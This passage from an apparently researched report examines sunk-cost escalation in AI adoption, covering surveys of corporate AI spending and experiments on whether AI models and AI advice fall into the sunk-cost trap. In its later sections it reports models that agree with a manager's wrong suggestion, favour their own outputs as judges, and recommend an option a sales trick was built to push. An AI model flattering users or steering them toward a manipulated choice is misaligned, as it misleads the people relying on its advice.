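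Persistence may also have come before frequent use, since developers who keep trying after failures are likely to become frequent users. Interviews at one point in time can't show which came first. Miller and colleagues also found that managers' demands for quick gains can leave developers with no time to learn the skills that would produce those gains. If so, learning time is a complementary investment, and some infrequent users may have given up too soon.

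Other people turn to AI more because they have done too little of the work themselves. *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (Cassee, Akirmak and colleagues, 2026) followed 43 software engineering students at the University of Victoria who built a web application in teams over a semester. Some students did not know the technologies they had to use and let AI write code they couldn't understand. When the code broke, they couldn't fix it, so they asked AI for more help. One student said they got a new error after each change and didn't know whether they were "stepping further or closer to" their end goal.

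The students relied more on AI after it had got them into trouble, which looks like escalation. But Cassee and colleagues trace this to missing knowledge, short deadlines and the expectation that students would use AI, and do not mention reluctance to waste earlier effort. To go back to working without AI, a student would first have had to learn how a large amount of unfamiliar code worked. With a deadline close, asking AI again may have been the best option left, even if using it less at the start would have been wiser.

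Some students did regain control, and they credited looser deadlines and a lecture and lab on working with AI. One method was to open a new chat when the AI went off track, which meant giving up the work put into the old one. The researchers did not try to count how many students regained control, so the study describes how this kind of reliance can grow but not how often it does.

### Giving up on AI after mistakes

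Much of the research on algorithms describes the opposite of escalation. In 2015, Dietvorst and colleagues reported that people often stop using an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it performs better than a person. Researchers call this algorithm aversion. Sunk costs could lead people from a disappointing first handover to a second only if their effect were stronger than this aversion.

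In *AI Advisor or Human Expert?*, Stachowicz and Idzikowska asked 212 people in an online study to imagine buying airline tickets, a winter jacket and shares. In each story, the buyer received advice from either an AI algorithm or a human expert, and the purchase turned out badly. Some participants read that the buyer had followed wrong advice, and others that the buyer had rejected correct advice. Participants then rated how willing they were to use the same source again, from 1 to 5.

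| Source | After following wrong advice | After rejecting right advice | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI algorithm | 1.86 | 3.56 | 2.71 |
| Human expert | 2.04 | 3.95 | 3.00 |

After following wrong advice, people were unwilling to go back to its source, whether that was an AI algorithm or a human expert. They preferred the expert overall, but the study did not confirm the prediction that they would punish the algorithm more for the same mistake. The 0.18 gap between the two after wrong advice was not statistically significant. Stachowicz and Idzikowska also warn that the design can't separate the effect of following advice from the effect of the advice being wrong, because the two always occurred together.

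The choices were hypothetical, and the study did not vary what people had spent on the advice, so it shows how people might react to a bad result when they have invested little in the adviser. An organisation that has spent a year connecting an AI system to its records could react differently.

The participants in Osaka repeatedly saw the algorithm make errors, and many kept paying for it. One possible reason is that share prices are hard to predict, so a bad forecast could look like bad luck, whereas the stories described a single clear failure. Algorithm aversion may therefore protect people least when a system's mistakes are hard to see. For example, an office will usually notice if its system refunds the wrong customer, but it may never learn that slightly unhelpful replies have driven customers away.

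Sunk costs can also make people rely less on an adviser. In *When Good Advice is Ignored*, Ronayne and Sgroi (2018) ran an experiment with 1,500 people, about a quarter of whom ignored advice that would have improved their chance of winning a bonus. People who were more prone to the sunk-cost fallacy took good advice less often, possibly because they were attached to their own efforts. An employee who has spent years developing a way to settle refund claims might resist handing the work to AI for the same reason.

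These forces may affect different people in the same organisation. Staff who use a system every day see its errors and have their own methods to protect, while the manager who decides whether to hand it more work may know mainly what it cost. If so, the manager is the person most exposed to a sunk-cost effect and has the most power to act on it, though none of these studies tested this.

### The missing experiment

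No published experiment seems to have varied how much people spent on an AI system and then measured whether they would give it a new task. Like Hanaki's, such a study could begin by asking people the most they would pay, in this case for a system that drafts replies to customers. A random draw would set the price at $1 or $8. The comparison would include only people who had offered at least $8, since they would buy at either price. Those who drew $1 would lose another $7 to an unrelated charge, so both groups would have the same amount of money left.

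Everyone would then use the same system on the same replies and see the same record of its mistakes. They would then decide whether to settle refund claims themselves or let the system do it, and their pay would depend on how many claims were settled correctly. The researchers would choose a system they knew to be slightly worse than people at refunds, so that handing over the task would be a mistake. Half of the participants would also estimate the system's accuracy on refunds before deciding. Higher estimates among those who had paid $8 would suggest that past spending increases reliance by making people more optimistic about the system.

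Two further comparisons would help to rule out other explanations.

| First group | Second group | What more handovers in the first group would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Paid $8 for the system | Paid $1 for it and lost $7 elsewhere | Money spent on a system makes people readier to extend it |
| Set up the system themselves | Studied a full record of the same setup for the same time | Effort has an effect beyond what people learn from it |
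| Can give refunds to the system they paid $8 for | Paid $8 too, but can give refunds only to a different system that is equally good | People are attached to their purchase, not just keen on AI |

The study would need about 1,600 people in each group to reliably detect an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation, which seems plausible for real choices. An effect of that size might raise the share of people who hand refunds over to the system from 45% to 50%. About 75 people in each group would be enough to detect an effect as large as the one in Ronayne's lottery-ticket experiment. Testing whether bad results on the first task strengthen the effect would require several times as many people, because researchers would also have to vary how well the system did at drafting.

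## Do organisations extend AI use after poor results?

Many organisations extend their use of AI after poor results. In surveys from 2025 and 2026, most executives planned to spend more on AI, although few could point to a clear financial return. Many organisations also cancelled or cut back AI projects, and those that carried on may have had reasons other than the money already spent. No published data seem able to separate these reasons.

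### Escalation in earlier computer projects

Organisations had trouble stopping failing computer projects long before they bought AI. In 1992 California began work on a statewide child support system, under a $75.5 million contract due to finish in September 1995. The project quickly ran over budget, but the state did not cancel it until November 1997, after spending $100 million directly. Keil, Mann and Rai use this case to introduce their survey of how often failing projects are continued in *Why Software Projects Escalate* (2000).

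Researchers sent a survey to 2,231 members of a US association of computer systems auditors, and 579 replied. A random 70% of the sample were asked about a troubled project that kept getting resources after the auditor thought it should be stopped or redirected. The other 30% were asked about a completed project that had gone smoothly.

The 361 most experienced auditors said that an average of 1.92 of their last five projects (38%) had escalated, and they estimated 30% over their whole careers. Escalation lasted 21 months on average. These estimates could be too high if employers send auditors mainly to troubled projects, or too low if employers that use auditors manage projects better than others do.

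Keil and colleagues then looked for factors that were more common in the escalated projects. The table gives odds ratios. An odds ratio of 4 means that if a project without the factor had an even chance of being in the escalated group, a project with it would have an 80% chance.

| Factor the auditor reported | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The decision maker argued that the project was nearly finished or had come too far to stop | 21.3 | 8.1 to 53.8 |
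| The decision maker hid or softened bad news | 7.3 | 2.5 to 21.1 |
| The decision maker cited past investment as a reason to continue | 4.2 | 2.1 to 8.2 |
| Bad news or a failed project could harm the decision maker's career | 3.7 | 1.2 to 11.5 |
| Stopping would make the decision maker look bad, or others saw the project as their "baby" | 3.6 | 1.5 to 8.4 |
| The decision maker started the project or was closely involved, and repeatedly supported it | 1.2 | 0.5 to 2.8 |

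Sunk costs may matter less than the fourfold figure suggests. Auditors who heard managers cite past investment often also heard them say the project was nearly finished, and Keil and colleagues tested the two arguments in separate models. So some of the apparent effect of sunk costs could come from the project being close to completion. Managers may also cite past spending mainly to persuade others, as the canal's supporters in Congress may have done.

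A bigger problem is that the survey compared escalated projects with projects that ran smoothly. Nobody needs to argue for continuing a project that is going well, so these arguments would be rare in the smooth group even if they had no influence. To learn what keeps failing projects going, researchers would have to compare them with failing projects that managers stopped. The survey is better evidence that escalation was common in computer projects than that sunk costs caused it.

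### Spending plans after disappointing returns

Teneo's *Scaling AI for Success* reports that 68% of chief executives planned to raise AI spending in 2026, even though they said fewer than half of their current AI projects had made a positive return. In October and November 2025, Teneo, which sells advice to companies, surveyed more than 350 chief executives of public companies with revenue of at least $1 billion.

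A company can make a profit even when fewer than half of its projects succeed. Suppose it runs ten projects that cost 100 each. If four of them return 300 each and the rest return nothing, the company has spent 1,000 and received 1,200. Teneo reports how many projects succeeded but not how much they earned, so its figures don't show whether these executives were responding to a loss.

Orgvue's *Human-first, machine enhanced* (2026) found that an even larger share of organisations, 83%, planned to spend more on AI, and 35% planned to increase their investment by half. It also reports that 78% of organisations had seen AI projects fail or stall in the pilot stage. If both figures describe the same organisations, at least 61% had a disappointing project and still planned to spend more. However, Orgvue elsewhere applies the 78% to projects rather than organisations, which would make this calculation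 invalid.

According to Orgvue's press release, *92% of organizations have invested in AI* (2026), the survey covered more than 1,000 senior decision makers. Orgvue blames the failures on poor workforce planning and sells workforce planning software, so it has an interest in finding that companies are keen on AI but bad at introducing it.

Other large surveys show a similar gap between spending and returns. In a PwC survey of 4,454 chief executives, 56% had seen no significant financial benefit from AI, as ITPro reports, and only one in eight had seen both lower costs and higher revenue. PwC says chief executives are "forging ahead" anyway. In BCG's *AI Radar 2026* (2026), companies expected to raise AI spending from 0.8% of revenue in 2025 to 1.7% in 2026. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) found that the share of respondents reporting a financial effect across their whole organisation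 had not changed in a year, yet most planned to invest more. All three firms sell advice on using AI.

These surveys find both increased spending and disappointing results, but they don't show that the extra money goes to the disappointing projects. A company that drops a failed chatbot and buys a coding assistant would report both a failure and a larger budget. It would be extending its use of AI without escalating its commitment to the chatbot.

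Company accounts also show little return so far. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, wrote in October 2026 that AI had produced "zero financial payoff" for US companies outside the technology sector (*No Signs of AI Payoff Outside the Tech Sector*). He compared the seven largest technology companies with the other 493 in the S&P 500. Lichtenberg reports that profit margins and inflation-adjusted revenue per worker were rising for the seven and flat for the rest (*AI's boost to the U.S. economy is nearing its peak, Goldman says*, 2026).

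Flat averages don't prove that AI has failed in those 493 companies. The comparison mixes heavy users with companies that barely use AI, and competition may force companies to pass their savings on to customers. Jan Hatzius of Goldman Sachs expects AI investment to pay off eventually, according to Lichtenberg. Apollo and Goldman both make money from investing, so neither is neutral.

Slok also wrote that mainstream companies are "pulling back" and have begun to treat AI use as a cost to control. If he is right, many companies are responding to poor returns as the forward-looking rule recommends, and the spending plans in the surveys may overstate what companies will actually spend.

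Investors have become more doubtful too. In Bank of America's November 2026 survey of fund managers, 52% expected at least one of the companies building the largest AI data centres to announce a spending cut within six months. Only 16% wanted companies in general to increase capital spending, the lowest share since May 2020 (HedgeCo's *Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006* (2026)). The 169 participants managed $461 billion between them, according to the Chinese financial news report *美银全球基金经理调查* (东方财富网, 2026). The bank earns money from trading and financing, and the value of the fund managers' investments depends on what companies do next.

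Many of the fund managers' answers concerned companies that build data centres, while most of the executives run companies that buy AI services. A data centre may turn out to be a bad investment even if its customers do well, so the contrast between the cautious investors and the eager executives does not show that the executives are defending their own decisions.

### Evidence that organisations stop

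Companies abandon many AI projects, especially before the projects are in regular use. S&P Global (2025) surveyed 1,006 professionals in North America and Europe. The share of companies that had dropped most of their AI projects before putting them into use rose from 17% to 42% in a year. The average organisation scrapped 46% of its projects between the first trial and wide adoption. S&P Global, which sells research on technology markets, has no obvious reason to exaggerate how often projects fail.

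These figures are evidence against the idea that any investment in AI traps a company into continuing. They are weaker evidence about systems already in use, because a trial usually costs much less than a full system and few people have rearranged their work around it. A high abandonment rate can also be a good sign, if companies are using trials to decide whether to invest more and dropping the ones that fail.

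More recent evidence covers AI agents, which can carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. In April and May 2026, KPMG's *Global AI Pulse Q2 2026* (2026) asked 2,145 senior leaders whether they had questioned, delayed or scaled back agents because the expected costs had begun to outweigh the value. Almost half (49%) had delayed or scaled back agents, and about another fifth had questioned them but changed nothing.

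About seven in ten of the organisations that had doubts about costs acted on those doubts. The rest may include cases of escalation, but some may have checked the figures and found good reasons to continue. KPMG, which sells AI consulting, presents the cutbacks as a sign of discipline rather than lost confidence. Average planned spending on AI was about the same as in the previous quarter.

The use of agents kept growing despite the cutbacks. KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey* (2026), which covers the United States, found that 62% of organisations were building, testing or deploying agents in the third quarter of 2026, up from 53% in the second. Both trends can hold because a company can narrow one use of agents while trying another.

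Statements about future cuts are weaker evidence. In a survey of 2,850 business leaders by G-P, a company that sells employment services, nearly 70% said they would reduce AI budgets if projects failed to deliver results (Fair Play Talks (2026)). People in escalation experiments might well have said the same before they began. Similarly, Stringham (2026) cites a June 2025 forecast, not a count of cancellations, in which the research firm Gartner predicted that companies would cancel more than 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027.

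### From a disappointing system to a more ambitious one

S&P Global's survey comes closest to showing that organisations hand more work to AI after poor results. Among respondents whose organisations had invested in generative AI, 46% said it had not had a strong positive effect on any business goal. Automating business processes was one of the main areas where the benefits had fallen short. Yet 58% of all respondents were looking for ways to use AI agents and assistants, and another 40% were open to them. Users expected agents to help most with automating tasks and processes.

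Many companies hoped to fix a disappointing result by giving AI more independence in the same kind of work. For example, an office whose AI drafts poor replies might adopt an agent that answers customers on its own. This could appeal to a manager who wants to rescue an earlier investment, because the agent's success would make the first purchase look like a useful step.

Agents might also be better suited to the work. A system that only drafts text leaves staff to look up an order, check the rules and issue a refund, so it may save little time even when its drafts are good. An agent that also does those tasks could save much more. S&P Global did not report whether the organisations with the worst results were the keenest on agents, or whether those that had spent more were keener than the rest.

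### Competition and slow returns

Companies may keep spending because they fear falling behind their rivals. In Orgvue's survey, 57% of business leaders said they had deployed AI because their competitors had. BCG (2026) found that Western chief executives were more likely than those elsewhere to say they invest to avoid falling behind or because they feel pressure.

Continuing to use AI can be sensible even when it loses money. Suppose a company expects to lose 10 a year by running an AI system, but would lose 30 a year in sales if it stopped and its rivals did not. It should keep the system. If all the companies reason this way, they may all end up worse off than if none had bought AI.

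The fear of falling behind competitors may be exaggerated. Investors surveyed for BCG's *Building Investor Confidence in AI Strategy* (2026) expected AI to increase profits and growth, but not necessarily to decide which companies win. Orgvue's question was also about why companies deployed AI, and a company deploying it for the first time has no past spending on it to protect. Competition may explain why many companies started using AI without explaining why they continued after poor results.

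Other companies may continue because they never expected quick returns. Among the heads of the largest companies in Teneo's survey, 84% expected a new AI project to take more than six months to pay off, while 53% of investors expected a return within six months. If early losses are part of the plan, as in the productivity J-curve, a poor first six months should not end a project.

This defence weakens if organisations keep postponing the date when they expect gains. A year before its 2026 survey, Orgvue found that most organisations expected to take full advantage of AI within 12 months. That did not happen, and 73% now expect it in the coming year. A company that has postponed its expected gains once may still be right to wait, but it should be able to explain why its first forecast was wrong.

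### Results that are hard to measure

Some organisations may not know that their results are poor. Only 35% of the leaders in KPMG's global survey said their organisation could fully see and monitor what its AI systems cost to run. The benefits can be harder to measure, since they take time to appear in a company's accounts (The Information's *Why Companies Can't Prove Their AI Spending Pays Off*). AI might save each office employee 20 minutes a day without changing profit, because staff use the time to answer customers more carefully.

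In KPMG's survey, 76% of leaders agreed that AI was delivering meaningful value, but only 7% said their organisation had reached the stage of established returns. The second question asked them to choose which of six stages best described their progress, so the other 93% were not all reporting losses. Still, a manager could quote the 76% to justify continuing or the 7% to justify stopping.

Poor measurement can lead organisations to keep spending even without bias, but it also makes bias harder to detect. Keil and colleagues found that escalated software projects were much more likely to have a decision maker who hid or softened bad news, which is easier when directors can't check the costs themselves. KPMG reports that organisations that could see all their costs were five times as likely to have established returns (15% against 3%), but well-run companies may be better at both.

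### Systems that improve quickly

The best reason to continue after a failure may be that AI is improving quickly. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, tracks the length of tasks that a system succeeds at 50% of the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) reports that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, which mostly involve software.

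At that rate, the length grows about tenfold in a year, so if the best system can complete one-hour tasks half the time, the best system a year later should complete ten-hour tasks half the time. A trial that failed last year because the task was too long for the system is therefore weak evidence of how a trial would go next year. The students in Staw's experiment had no comparable reason to expect a struggling division to recover.

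Other failures may persist even as models improve. Succeeding half the time is not good enough for settling refunds, and progress on software tasks may not carry over to a job that depends on a company's own rules. A better model won't help if the trial failed because customer records were incomplete.

Fast improvement may also be a reason to stop for now and come back later. A manager who expects the next version to fix the problems has a reason to buy that version, but not necessarily to keep paying for the current one. Suppose keeping the current system will lose a company 50 this year, and a better version will gain it 80 next year. If the company continues, it gains 30 in total. If it stops now and pays 20 to start again next year, it gains 60. Continuing is better only if restarting would cost more than 50, or if the company learns something valuable by continuing this year.

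### What data would identify escalation?

Each explanation predicts a different pattern of spending, so researchers could test them with records of individual projects.

| Explanation | Pattern that would support it |
|---|---|
| Sunk-cost effect | Of two projects with equal prospects, the one that has cost more so far is more likely to get further money |
| Self-justification or career interests | Funding falls when the original sponsor leaves for an unrelated reason |
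| Competition | Funding rises after rivals adopt AI, however much the company has already spent |
| Expected delay | Funding continues until the planned date for gains, then falls if they have not arrived |
| Poor measurement | Companies respond more to bad results once they can see their costs and savings |
| Fast improvement | Funding rises after better models appear, including at companies that had spent nothing before |

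To test for a sunk-cost effect, researchers would need to know what each project had cost, what it would cost to continue or stop, and what benefits the company could expect. They would then check whether past spending predicted further funding among projects with the same prospects. The data would also have to include projects that managers stopped.

Forecasts of a project's benefits should come from people who don't know how much the company has spent on it. Past spending may lead a manager to expect savings of $50,000 from a project that an outsider would expect to save $40,000. If researchers compared only projects for which managers had forecast $50,000, they could miss this bias, because the forecasts would already include it.

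Past spending also needs to vary for reasons unrelated to the quality of the system. Suppose several companies in one country sign the same contract, priced in dollars, and their currency suddenly falls by 20%. Those that paid the week before have spent less in their own currency than those that pay the week after, but they all have the same system and face the same future prices. If the companies that spent more go on to give the system more work, sunk costs are a plausible reason. The payment would have to be small compared with their budgets, so that the difference in remaining money did not affect their decisions.

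Researchers could run a separate test by studying what happens to funding when a project's sponsor leaves, as in the research on bank loans. If funding fell suddenly after a manager retired on a date set years earlier, that would suggest the manager's pride or career concerns had helped sustain it. It would not show that the earlier funding was a mistake, because newcomers can also give up too early, as some of the poker players did. To judge that, researchers would need to follow the projects long enough to see which decisions turned out well.

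Such a study should also record each new task given to AI separately, because a company's AI budget can grow even when it gives AI no new tasks. Its staff may use the same system more often, or the supplier may raise its price. The surveys from 2025 and 2026 mostly report budgets or the number of companies using AI, rather than new tasks.

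## Does asking an AI system whether to continue help or hurt?

A manager deciding whether to give an AI system more work may ask an AI system for advice. That advice could correct the manager's own bias if it depends only on future costs and benefits, but could reinforce the bias if it depends on how much the company has already spent. In most tests with short written cases, AI models have not favoured a bad project because of past spending. They do worse when the prompt gives them a personal stake in the project or a record of unsuccessful work. In a large experiment with people, AI advice seemed to weaken the influence of past spending, but many participants dropped out, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

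### Staw's investment task with an AI model in charge

*Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) reports four studies of OpenAI's o4-mini, with 6,500 trials in total. In each of the first study's 2,000 trials, the model divided the $20 million in Staw's case. In half of these trials, the model had chosen which division to fund first and was told that its job depended on sound judgement. In the other half, a predecessor had made that choice.

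| Who divided the $20 million | Given to the first choice after bad results | After good results |
|---|---|---|
| Staw's students, responsible for the first choice | $13.0 million | $9.2 million |
| o4-mini, responsible for the first choice | $4.65 million | $14.41 million |
| o4-mini, not responsible | $5.18 million | $14.19 million |

The model did the opposite of Staw's students. After bad results, it gave about three-quarters of the money to the other division, and slightly more than that when it had made the first choice itself. As with the students, these allocations don't show whether it decided well. The model's training data may also have included descriptions of this famous experiment and its usual lesson.

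In the second study, also with 2,000 trials, the model acted as a consultant to the executive who had chosen the division. It never supported putting more money into a failing division. But it supported moving money away from a failing division in only 13% of trials and away from a recovering one in 86%, the reverse of what a consultant trying to limit losses would do. The researchers may have coded some answers wrongly, so the 0% support for putting more money into a failing division may not be reliable either.

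In the third study, two AI agents exchanged three rounds of messages about a failing investment, over 500 trials. When one agent had the final say and the other only advised, the pair escalated in 46% of trials. When they decided as equals, they escalated in 99%. Barkett and colleagues see this as a warning about letting AI systems decide together, but their figures conflict. They report that consumer products received an average of 46% of the money in one condition and 99% in the other, but only 49% overall. Because the two conditions were almost equal in size, the overall average should be about 73%. Someone should repeat the study before anyone relies on it.

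The model escalated most clearly in the fourth study. Over 2,000 trials, it played a finance executive who had championed a declining division for two decades. The executive held stock options that depended on the division and faced job insecurity, a divorce and a child's college fees. The model gave the division 69% of a $50 million budget on average, and at least 60% in 97% of trials.

The study didn't include a version of this story without the personal pressures, so it can't show how much they mattered. An executive with stock options in a division also has a selfish reason to fund it, so the model may have just played the part well, which would be an agency problem rather than a sunk-cost effect. The result still suggests that managers should be careful about what they tell an AI adviser. If they describe what cancelling a project would do to their careers, the advice may suit them better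 than the company.

### How a model can choose correctly and still be influenced

Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, tested TypeSafe AI's model Jev, which picks from a fixed list of options and gives each one a probability instead of writing text. They gave Jev an investment question from Arkes and Blumer and an edited version of it, each with and without earlier spending. Jev chose not to invest in any of its 2,000 responses, but it gave investing a higher probability when the question mentioned earlier spending.

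| Version | Probability of investing, no earlier spending | With earlier spending, "No" listed first | With earlier spending, "Yes" listed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.00% | 7.12% | 5.92% |
| Edited | 0.00% | 9.16% | 9.39% |

Jev selects the option with the highest probability. With two options, it chooses to invest only if the probability of investing is above 50%, so a rise from 1% to 7% doesn't change its answer. Anyone who looked only at Jev's answers would conclude that past spending had no effect.

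The effect could matter when the decision is close. If past spending always added six percentage points, it would raise the chance of investing in a project from 46% to 52% and reverse the answer. The effect might be larger for uncertain projects than for hopeless ones. The rise from 1% to 7.12% multiplies the odds of investing by about 7.6, and the same multiplication would raise a 30% chance to 76%. Imperatrice and colleagues tested only projects that Jev firmly rejected, so their results don't show which calculation is more accurate for closer decisions.

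Software can also act on the probability itself. Imperatrice and colleagues give the example of a customer-service system that handles a request automatically if the model gives automatic handling a probability of at least 80%, and otherwise passes the request to a person. A fall from 83% to 77% would send the request to a person, even though automatic handling would still be the model's most probable answer.

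Some of the rise may be reasonable, because the original question probably used the radar-blank plane story, in which the company that had already invested also had the better offer.

### Tests of other models

Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, found almost no sunk-cost effect in gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. Mentioning an earlier investment changed the share of responses in favour of continuing by at most 1.9 percentage points, compared with about 35 points in people. The result held for textbook and invented cases, whether or not the prompt named the experiment. However, the prompts stated that continuing had poor prospects and that stopping was more cost-effective, which a manager seeking advice would probably not know.

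Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested seven models, including versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1. On average across five cases about escalation, an earlier commitment made each model less willing to continue, the opposite of the human pattern. Five cases are too few to make this result reliable. If the tendency is real, it is also a bias, because past spending should not affect whether a project continues. Across the six biases in the study, longer reasoning did not reliably make the models less biased.

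*CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three older models on cases from the same collection. Sunk cost was one of 30 judgement biases, and the main results combine all 30. On average, adding the biasing information shifted answers by 2.7 to 7.7 points on a 100-point scale. These averages are weak evidence about sunk costs, since effects in opposite directions can cancel out.

Huang and colleagues also tried telling the models to think carefully and consider only objective facts and expected outcomes. Accuracy on the judgement biases fell by an average of 4.4 percentage points. Sunk cost was not among the five biases the instruction helped most or the five it worsened most. A manager therefore can't assume that asking an AI system to be objective will make it objective.

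Other results vary by model. Huang and colleagues cite earlier research in which models recommended continuing failing projects when the prompt mentioned past spending. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) used a task that measures how long people stick with a goal they should abandon. Qwen3 32B and Gemini 2.5 Pro persisted about as much as people did, while the persistence of other models ranged between extremes.

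### When the AI system inherits a dead end

AI agents often start from a record of earlier work, which may affect them differently from a sentence about money. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, asked nine models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to answer questions by searching small collections of invented documents. Each agent received a record of ten earlier steps. Depending on the condition, these steps either followed a trail that could not lead to the answer or covered unrelated documents. The records were about the same length in both conditions. The agent could then run searches or open documents up to 12 times.

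After the unrelated record, eight of the nine models always switched to a productive line of search. Most agents still switched after the dead-end record, but the rate fell in eight of the nine models. It fell by 15 percentage points for Opus 5, 5 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 63.5 points for Qwen3-Next.

Self-justification doesn't seem to be the cause. In a separate comparison, Xiao and Yu described the same dead-end work either as the agent's own or as a previous assistant's, and found no detectable difference. The agents may simply have been following the prompt, which told them to continue from where they had left off. A company that wants an AI agent to review a struggling project may do better to give it a short statement of the problem than the full history of attempts to fix it.

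### Do people decide better with AI advice?

An adviser that handles sunk costs well is useful only if people listen to it. In August 2025, the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a British organisation that studies how people make decisions, tested this with 3,793 adults in the UK and the US (*How does LLM use affect decision-making?*, 2025). Participants imagined that they had booked a hotel room for a club's annual meeting. Some had paid a non-refundable $300, while others had paid a $30 deposit, with $270 still due on the day. A library then offered a better room for free.

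One group had no AI. A second group could consult an assistant built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a third had to send it at least one message before answering. A fourth group had to consult a version that asked questions to encourage reflection instead of giving answers. The percentages below are approximate because they are sums of estimates from BIT's statistical model.

| Group | Chose the hotel after paying $30 | Chose the hotel after paying $300 | Gap (percentage points) |
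|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 23% | 52% | 29 |
| Could consult AI | 24% | 47% | 23 |
| Had to consult AI | 16% | 32% | 16 |
| Had to consult AI that only asked questions | 29% | 53% | 24 |

Only the group that had to consult the ordinary assistant had a significantly smaller gap than the group without AI. That assistant told people that the library was the better choice whatever they had spent. People who had paid $300 and used the version that asked questions kept the hotel about as often as people without AI.

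The 29-point gap probably overstates the sunk-cost effect. People who had paid $300 for the hotel owed nothing more, while those who had paid $30 still owed $270. Someone who slightly preferred the hotel, perhaps to avoid changing the plan, could sensibly keep it if it was fully paid for but drop it if they still owed $270. A better test would have varied the amount already paid and kept the remaining cost the same.

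BIT then took the AI away and asked how likely people were to see a film with terrible reviews, with or without a ticket they had already bought. The sunk-cost effect did not differ significantly between the groups. The advice had helped people with one decision but had not taught them to handle the next one, though they had only had one short conversation with the AI.

The assistant also reduced the opposite mistake, giving up on a good option after one bad result. In another scenario, taxi drivers had taken the more reliable of two routes to the airport. Without AI, people were 32 percentage points more likely to choose the less reliable route next time if the passenger had missed the flight. Among those who had to consult the assistant, the difference was 10 points.

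The assistant's advice about magazine subscriptions made people easier to manipulate. When BIT added a clearly inferior option at the same price as the most expensive one, the share choosing the cheapest subscription fell by about 10 percentage points among people without AI and about 30 among those who had to consult it. The assistant could recognise the inferior option as a sales trick and still recommend the expensive subscription the trick was meant to sell.

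### What the dropouts do to the result

Consulting the assistant took time, and many people gave up on the survey. The completion rate was 94% without AI, 83% when AI was optional, 70% when people had to consult it and 65% when it asked questions. BIT assigned people to groups at random, but those who finished were not a random selection.

Dropout could make consulting AI appear to help when it doesn't. Suppose each group starts with 100 people who have paid $300, and AI changes nobody's mind. Without AI, 52 choose the hotel. In the group that has to consult AI, 30 people leave, all of whom would have chosen the hotel. Of the remaining 70, 22 choose it, or 31%, close to the 32% in BIT's results.

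Under worst-case assumptions about who left, BIT found that the sunk-cost result could shrink substantially or even reverse. Such an extreme pattern is unlikely, but people who lack the patience to read advice may well be more likely to stay with their original booking. A more encouraging BIT analysis covered all 4,412 people who answered the hotel question, including those who quit later. The sunk-cost gap still fell from 27 points without AI to 14 among those who had to consult it. However, this analysis leaves out people who quit before reaching the question.

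### Asking an AI system about its own future

None of these studies tested an AI system's advice about extending its own use. For example, a company might ask the system that drafts its replies whether to let it settle refunds too. The system's developer would earn more if the answer were yes, and earlier research cited by Imperatrice and colleagues found that models acting as judges can favour their own outputs. This doesn't show that the advice would be biased, but it could still be unsound even if the system does well on questions about hotels and planes.

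The manager's own opinion could be a bigger problem. Xiao and Yu also tested what happens when a user suggests a wrong answer and asks the agent to check it. Accuracy fell by 42 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol, with no detectable loss for Opus 5. So with some models, a manager who says "I think we should extend it, but can you check?" may just get agreement.

An AI adviser that ignores past spending can still give bad advice, because it relies on the manager's forecasts. If past spending has made the manager too optimistic about extending the project, even an unbiased adviser may recommend the extension.

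Managers could check for some of these problems by asking the same question in separate conversations, with and without the amount already spent. Both versions should include the system's record of results, which is evidence about future performance. Answers can vary by chance, so each version needs several tries. If the recommendations still differ between versions, past spending has probably influenced them. Nobody seems to have tested whether this check leads to better decisions.

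Researchers could test self-assessment directly by giving an AI system the records of a drafting tool and asking whether the tool should take over refunds. They would describe the tool as the AI system itself in half of the prompts and as a rival product in the other half. They would also vary the amount already spent and include some cases where they knew staff settled refunds better. Managers would then read the advice and decide, because a biased recommendation does harm only if someone follows it.

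## Which methods for backing out have worked in studies?

De-escalation means reducing or ending investment in a course of action that is going badly. Researchers have studied several ways to encourage it, including replacing the person in charge and describing the choice differently. Replacing the person in charge has the best evidence, most of it from banks, although newcomers sometimes cut good business along with bad. The evidence for the other methods comes mainly from small experiments with imaginary projects, and at least one result has failed to replicate. Nobody seems to have tested any of these methods on a decision to give an AI system more work, so every suggestion about AI below is an inference.

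A method can also do harm by leading managers to end projects that would have recovered. Suppose a company has 100 struggling projects. Sixty of them should end, and ending one saves 50 on average. The other 40 would recover, and ending one of those loses 80. If a method leads managers to stop an extra 20% of each group, they end 12 more bad projects and 8 more good ones. The company saves 600 but loses 640, so it would have done better without the method. Most experiments on de-escalation use a project designed to be hopeless, so they can't detect this kind of harm.

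### Putting someone else in charge

A newcomer has no earlier choice to defend and can blame the losses on a predecessor. In *Escalation at the credit window*, Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997) followed 132 California banks for nine years to test whether replacing executives helps. After senior executives left, banks set aside more money for loan losses and wrote off more bad loans. Loan losses did not predict which executives would leave, so the banks don't seem to have dismissed people for bad lending. But something else, such as a change of owner, could have caused both the departures and the write-offs.

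India's government-controlled banks allow a better test because their chief executives must retire at 60, regardless of how the bank is doing. *The Role of Bank CEOs In Zombie Lending During A Crisis* (Tantri, 2025) studied 27 of these banks during the global financial crisis. Eleven got a new chief executive during the crisis because the old one had reached retirement age. At the time, the central bank was letting banks ease the terms of loans to struggling borrowers without recording a loss, which made bad lending easy to hide.

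Tantri looked at loans to firms whose earnings had not covered their interest payments even before the crisis. In a given quarter, banks with a new chief executive were 1.1 percentage points less likely to make such a firm a new loan, a fall of 28.9% from a rate of about 3.8%. They were also 29.6% less likely to ease the terms of these firms' existing loans. The chief executives who stayed don't seem to have been acting on better information. Auditors from the central bank later found larger unrecorded losses at their banks, and firms that borrowed from banks with new chief executives increased their investment more.

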